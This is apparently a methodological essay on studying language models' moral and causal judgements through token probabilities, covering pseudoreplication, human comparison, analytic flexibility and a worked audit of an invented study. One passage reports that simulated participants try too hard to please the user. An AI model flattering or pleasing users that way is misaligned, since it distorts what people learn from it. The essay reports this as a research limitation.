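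The problem may also lie in the stories. Dillion and colleagues found that models were further from the human average on scenarios that people found confusing, such as one in which someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". GPT-5 predicted people's confusion ratings well (correlation 0.81), so a model can help find confusing scenarios before a study starts.

If both measures are reliable and the stories are clear, the conclusion depends on the intended reading of the probability:

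| P(yes) is meant as | Compare it with | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a statement | Confidence stated in words | An answer key shows which is better calibrated |
| Strength of a judgement | Ratings on a scale | A different order of stories is a problem, a different level isn't |
| Share of people who say yes | A stated proportion | Human answers settle it |
| How often the model says yes | Written replies to the same prompt | The replies are right by definition |

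The second row is the hard one to interpret for questions about blame, because human ratings can show which readout is closer to people's judgements, but there is no outside standard for which is closer to the model's own.

Sentence scoring can't supply the standard, although it looks the most direct. After the story about Billy, a researcher could score "The horse broke because of Billy" and the same sentence about Suzy, in the version where Billy is allowed on the horse and the version where he isn't. These are invented log-probabilities:

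| Sentence | Billy allowed | Billy forbidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horse broke because of Billy. | −9.0 | −7.8 | +1.2 |
| The horse broke because of Suzy. | −9.5 | −9.3 | +0.2 |

The rule adds 1.0 more to the sentence about Billy than to the one about Suzy. As in Ivanova and colleagues' test, each sentence is its own baseline, so length and word frequency cancel. But the result shows what a narrator would probably write next, and narrators leave obvious things out, so a low probability doesn't count as a "no". Many moral questions, such as whether it would be permissible to break a promise to save a stranger's job, also have no natural sentence to score.

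Written answers don't reveal a deeper judgement either, because the model samples them from the same kind of distribution that gives "yes" its probability. A long reply that begins by blaming Billy will also tend to go on blaming him. But written answers are what users see, and they can be qualified with words like "partly".

Without a standard, the researcher can still find out which conclusions hold under every readout. Suppose the results for Billy look like this:

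| Readout | Billy allowed | Billy forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised yes-probability | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Free replies that call Billy a cause | 35% | 60% |
| Average rating of "Billy caused it", from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

All three measures rise when the rule is added, so the effect of the rule doesn't depend on the format. Their results differ for the permitted Billy, who counts as a cause by the yes/no question but mostly not by the free replies. A study that used only the yes/no question could report the rule's effect with some confidence, but it would lack good grounds for claiming that the model holds a permitted child responsible.

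## Analysing, reporting and judging a study

Using more stories lets a study report the rule's effect more firmly, while querying the model more times helps much less. If a researcher reads the probability of "yes" a hundred times for each of 18 stories, the resulting 1,800 numbers come from only 18 stories.

### Stories are the sample

Suppose forbidding the act raises the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 0.6 over 18 stories, with a standard deviation of 1.2 between stories. The standard error is 1.2/√18, or 0.28, and the 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 1.20. A program that treats all 1,800 readings as independent gets a standard error of 0.028 and an interval from 0.54 to 0.66. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) lists this mistake, called pseudoreplication, among the common failures of such studies. Huang avoided it by resampling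 the dilemmas, with at most 18 per comparison. The 1.35 million requests made the estimate for each dilemma stable but added no degrees of freedom.

New wordings of a story add less information than new stories do. The effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of readings, $m$ is the number of readings per story and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that lies between stories. With 12 wordings of each of 18 stories and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 216 readings are worth about 33 independent ones. If $\rho$ is 1, they are worth 18.

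To resample by story, the researcher averages each story's effect over wordings, then draws 18 stories at random with replacement and records their average effect. After repeating the draw a few thousand times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of these averages as the interval. With only 18 stories, this interval is about a tenth too narrow, so an interval based on the t distribution, like the one above, is safer.

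It may seem odd to put an interval around a number that the network computes exactly. The reading for Billy's story is exact, but the researcher usually wants to draw a conclusion about rule-breaking in general, and 18 other stories would have given a different average. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about experimental materials in 1973. (A claim about only these 18 stories needs no such interval.)

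Wordings and model versions are further sources of uncertainty. Huang's intervals hold both fixed, so they don't cover the change that a new wording or an updated model would bring. A study with many wordings can resample the wordings too, while one with only three should show the result for each. A few versions of one model aren't a random sample, so it is best to report each version's results separately and limit the claim to those versions.

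### Comparing the model with people

A fair comparison gives people and the model the same instructions and answer options. The number of questions per conversation also matters. *MacBehaviour* supports either starting a new conversation for each question or keeping earlier questions and answers in the prompt. The second design is closer to most experiments on people, who answer many items in a row, but the model's earlier answers can influence its later ones, as solved examples do. If each person read only one story, each conversation with the model should contain only one.

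The measures also have to match, so a model's probability of "yes" should be compared with the share of people who say yes, not with their average rating. Suppose that every participant rates "Billy caused it" at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and would also answer "yes" if asked. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average rating is 0.67, but the share who say yes is 1. A model with a yes-probability of 0.67 would match the rescaled rating but be 33 percentage points below the share.

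People and the model may have different thresholds for how strong a judgement must be before they answer "yes". Lin therefore requires evidence of measurement invariance before anyone compares human and model averages. Here, measurement invariance means that equally strong judgements lead to the same answer in people and in the model. A single yes/no question can't provide that evidence. Comparing the direction of an effect requires only that each threshold stay the same when the story changes.

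A match in the size of an effect can also be easier to achieve than it looks. Researchers often call two effects equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies within a margin $\delta$ that they set in advance. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that a prediction of no effect at all passes this test whenever

$$|b_H| + 1.645\,\text{SE}_H < \delta$$

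where $b_H$ is the human effect and $\text{SE}_H$ is its standard error. If breaking the rule raises the share of people who say yes by 0.06, with a standard error of 0.02, the left side is 0.093. With a margin of 0.10, a model that ignores the rule entirely would count as equivalent to people. The researcher can check this before querying any model.

Shao and colleagues applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, the predictions passed on 58 of 156 comparisons, but a prediction of zero also passed on 42 of those 58. The other 16 are evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments, because an unresponsive model with the same noise would have produced only 1.58 such cases on average.

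Shao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change. The model passed three of four equivalence tests on people's intentions, but a prediction of zero effect would have passed all four. Its answers about what others think shifted by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for people. Shao and colleagues decided to emphasise that result only after seeing it.

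### Can a model stand in for participants?

The claim that a model gives "yes" a higher probability when Billy breaks a rule is about the model, so it can be tested without human data. The model's answers are at best indirect evidence for a claim about people, such as that they blame Billy more when he breaks a rule.

Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that the idea of replacing participants with models involves six fallacies:

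- treating next-token prediction as human intelligence;
- assuming that a model represents the average person;
- taking agreement with human data as an explanation of human thinking;
- attributing a mind to the model;
- treating a label such as "Black woman" as if it fixed how a person answers;
- using models as a primary source of evidence about the human mind.

The first and fourth depend on disputed views about minds, and the practical case against replacement doesn't need them. The second is more troublesome because developers want models to be more accurate and helpful than the average person, so improving a model can make it a worse substitute for people. The third holds whatever models turn out to be, since different mechanisms can produce the same output, as when a digital clock and a mechanical one show the same time. On the last, Lin points out that researchers need human data to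 confirm that a model's results generalise to people, which removes much of the reason for using the model.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, make that last argument precise. They define the error as the model's answer minus the human one. An effect estimated from the model then equals the human effect plus the change in the error between conditions:

| | Billy allowed | Billy forbidden | Effect |
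|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who say yes | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Model's yes-probability | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Error | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In this invented example, the model is always within 0.15 of the human figure, but its effect is twice as large. If it had made the same error of 0.15 in both conditions, the effect would have been right. So a generally accurate model can still get an effect wrong if its error changes with the manipulation. Checking for this requires human answers to both versions.

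The remedy is to collect human answers for a random subset of the texts, estimate the change in the error and subtract it. (One equation in the paper adds it, which is wrong and contradicts the paper's text.) In simulations where models labelled 5,000 bills from the US Congress by topic, human labels for 250 bills gave nearly unbiased estimates, and 125 worked about as well. Most experiments with stories use fewer than 125 stories, so the researcher may as well ask people about all of them.

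Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, contrast this kind of statistical calibration with what they call heuristic validation, in which researchers show that a model agrees with people in one setting and then trust it in another. They argue that substituting a model's responses directly for people's is safe only if the model has not trained on the study's materials and its errors do not affect the quantity being estimated. Checking the second condition would require the human data the researcher hoped to avoid collecting. In one simulation they cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

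Calibration avoids this bias, but so far it has only slightly reduced the number of human decisions needed. In a study of moral dilemmas, researchers added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions.

The case for simulation is strongest in early research. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) concede that simulated participants vary too little, try too hard to please the user and may produce humanlike answers by unhumanlike means. They argue that these problems can be addressed and that models are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false positive. Their best evidence comes from what appears to be the same set of 70 experiments. GPT-4's predictions of the effects scored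 91% on a correlation adjusted for measurement error, compared with 84% for laypeople's.

This defence gives little support to reading a yes-probability as the share of people who would say yes. Anthis and colleagues cite a comparison of three ways to get a distribution of human answers from a model, in which token probabilities did worst and proportions stated by the model did best. They also suggest asking the model to predict people's answers as an expert would, instead of asking it to play a participant.

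Using models is risky even in pilot studies, because they find too many effects. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. But the models also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, its significant results would be no evidence of a human effect. I think a model is a reasonable tool for drafting and sorting stories before people read them, but a poor one for deciding which effects are real.

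### Choosing the prompt after seeing the results

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows how much a researcher's choices can change the outcome. Cummins simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the personal details in the prompt and the grouping of the questions. The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real people, but the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The range was the same at a temperature of zero, so random sampling of answers can't explain most of it.

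Choosing the best configuration afterwards didn't solve the problem. Cummins split the participants in half and picked the configuration that came closest to the human correlation in the first half. It was off by 0.003 in that half and by 0.381 in the second. Part of this gap comes from noise in the human data, since 85 people are too few for a stable correlation. In a second study, with 500 people and a different measure, the chosen configuration held up better, scoring 0.877 in the first half and 0.804 in the second.

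The same selection inflates an effect like Billy's. Suppose the rule has no effect on average, but the estimate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. A researcher who tries ten independent wordings and reports only the largest estimate will get about 0.46 on average. If each wording has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in ten wordings is 40%. Similar wordings inflate the result less than independent ones, but a researcher can also choose among models, examples and readouts.

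Preregistration limits how much a researcher can adjust a study after seeing the results. Before collecting data, the researcher files a dated plan that names the stories, wordings, model, main measure and rules for excluding replies. This is weaker protection with language models than with people, because anyone can run the whole experiment privately in an afternoon and then register it. Preregistration is more convincing if the researcher develops the prompt on one set of stories and tests it on another set written afterwards. It also helps to report the result for every wording, ordered from smallest to largest, which psychologists call a specification curve. A researcher can justify dropping a wording if its coverage is low or the model misunderstood the question.

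### An audit of an invented study

This example study is invented. A researcher writes 18 stories like the one about Billy, each in two versions, one where the act is allowed and one where it breaks a rule. The researcher asks an instruction-tuned, open-weight model "Did he cause it?" about each version. The average normalised yes-probability rises from 0.48 when the act is allowed to 0.62 when it breaks a rule. The researcher concludes that the model, like people, treats rule-breakers as more of a cause.

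The first thing to ask for is the reversed question, "Is it false that he caused it?", where "no" means that he did:

| Answer that makes him the cause | Act allowed | Act forbidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to "Did he cause it?" | 0.48 | 0.62 | +0.14 |
| "No" to "Is it false that he caused it?" | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.535 | +0.045 |

The effect shrinks from 14 points to 4.5. "Yes" became more likely on both questions, by 14 points on the first and 5 on the second. A general rise of 9.5 points in "yes", plus an effect of 4.5 points on the causal judgement, would produce these numbers. But the model may also be bad at answering "Is it false that…?", in which case the average understates a real effect.

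Control questions can help decide between these explanations. Suppose the researcher adds several with similar baselines, and the probability of "yes" rises on them by an average of 9 points. This is consistent with a general rise. Subtracting those 9 points from the original 14 leaves 5, which is close to the balanced estimate.

Coverage is 0.97 in both versions, so longer replies can't account for much of the change. Every prompt begins with the same two sums, and the answer to the second is "yes". This may raise the probability of "yes" in both versions, so the 0.48 and 0.62 aren't good evidence of whether the model treats these people as causes. The difference between the versions is more reliable, because the sums are the same in both. If the prompts had begun instead with solved stories in which the rule-breaker was the cause, even the difference would have been worthless as evidence.

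The paper reports a very small p-value based on 1,800 readings. If each story is instead treated as one observation, the original effect of 14 points has a standard deviation of 18 and a 95% interval from 5 to 23. The balanced effect of 4.5 points has a standard deviation of 12 and an interval from −1.5 to 10.5. The human data are average ratings on a seven-point scale, so they can't be used to compare the size of the effect in people with its size in the model.

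The strongest sentence that these data allow is something like this:

> Across 18 stories, breaking a rule raised this model's probability of "yes" to "Did he cause it?" by 14 points. It also raised the probability of "yes" to control questions by 9 points. With the wording balanced, the effect was 4.5 points (95% interval −1.5 to 10.5).

An effect of 10 points is still compatible with the data, so this doesn't show that the model ignores the rule. With the same spread between stories, a study would need about 60 stories to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.5 points.

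### Which faults are fatal

Some faults leave no reason to believe that the rule changed the model's judgement. Others leave a smaller claim standing:

| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| "Yes" rises as much on well-matched control questions | Fatal |
| The examples in the prompt demonstrate the effect | Fatal |
| The two versions of the story came with different examples or wordings | Fatal |
| The researcher chose the prompt for its result and didn't test new stories | Fatal |
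| Coverage differs greatly between versions and nobody read the full replies | Fatal until somebody reads them |
| The analysis counts queries as if they were stories | Fatal to the p-value, but anyone with the readings for each story can redo it |
| The model has an unknown constant lean | The study can report differences in log-odds but no verdicts |
| The study tested one model | The claim covers that model and version |
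| There are no human data | The study can't support a claim about people |
| The model had to answer yes or no | The claim covers forced choices, and the model might have said "partly" |

Leaving out a control question is less serious than failing one, because the effect may still be real. But until someone asks the control question, the study shows only that "yes" became more likely.

### What to report

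A general checklist for behavioural research with language models already exists. It is called GUIDE-LLM, and *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces it. It begins by asking what the researchers used the models for, and asks for separate answers for each model if several had different purposes. To redo a study of yes-probabilities, a reader also needs:

- the exact text sent to the model, including the system prompt, the chat template, any examples and any words written at the start of the reply;
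- whether each question had its own conversation;
- the token forms counted as "yes" and "no", and the position where the researcher read them;
- the coverage and log-odds for every story, version and wording, including the control questions;
- every wording tried and discarded, with the reason;
- the model's full name and version, the provider and the dates of the queries;
- the temperature, the reasoning setting and the number of reasoning tokens the model actually used;
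- refusals, missing token probabilities and excluded stories, with the rule for handling them;
- the code, the raw output and any departure from the registered plan.

The log-odds for every story are the most useful item on this list, and they fit in a small spreadsheet. A reader can use them to recompute the intervals, check for saturation and combine the original and reversed questions, even after a provider withdraws the model and nobody can run the prompts again.
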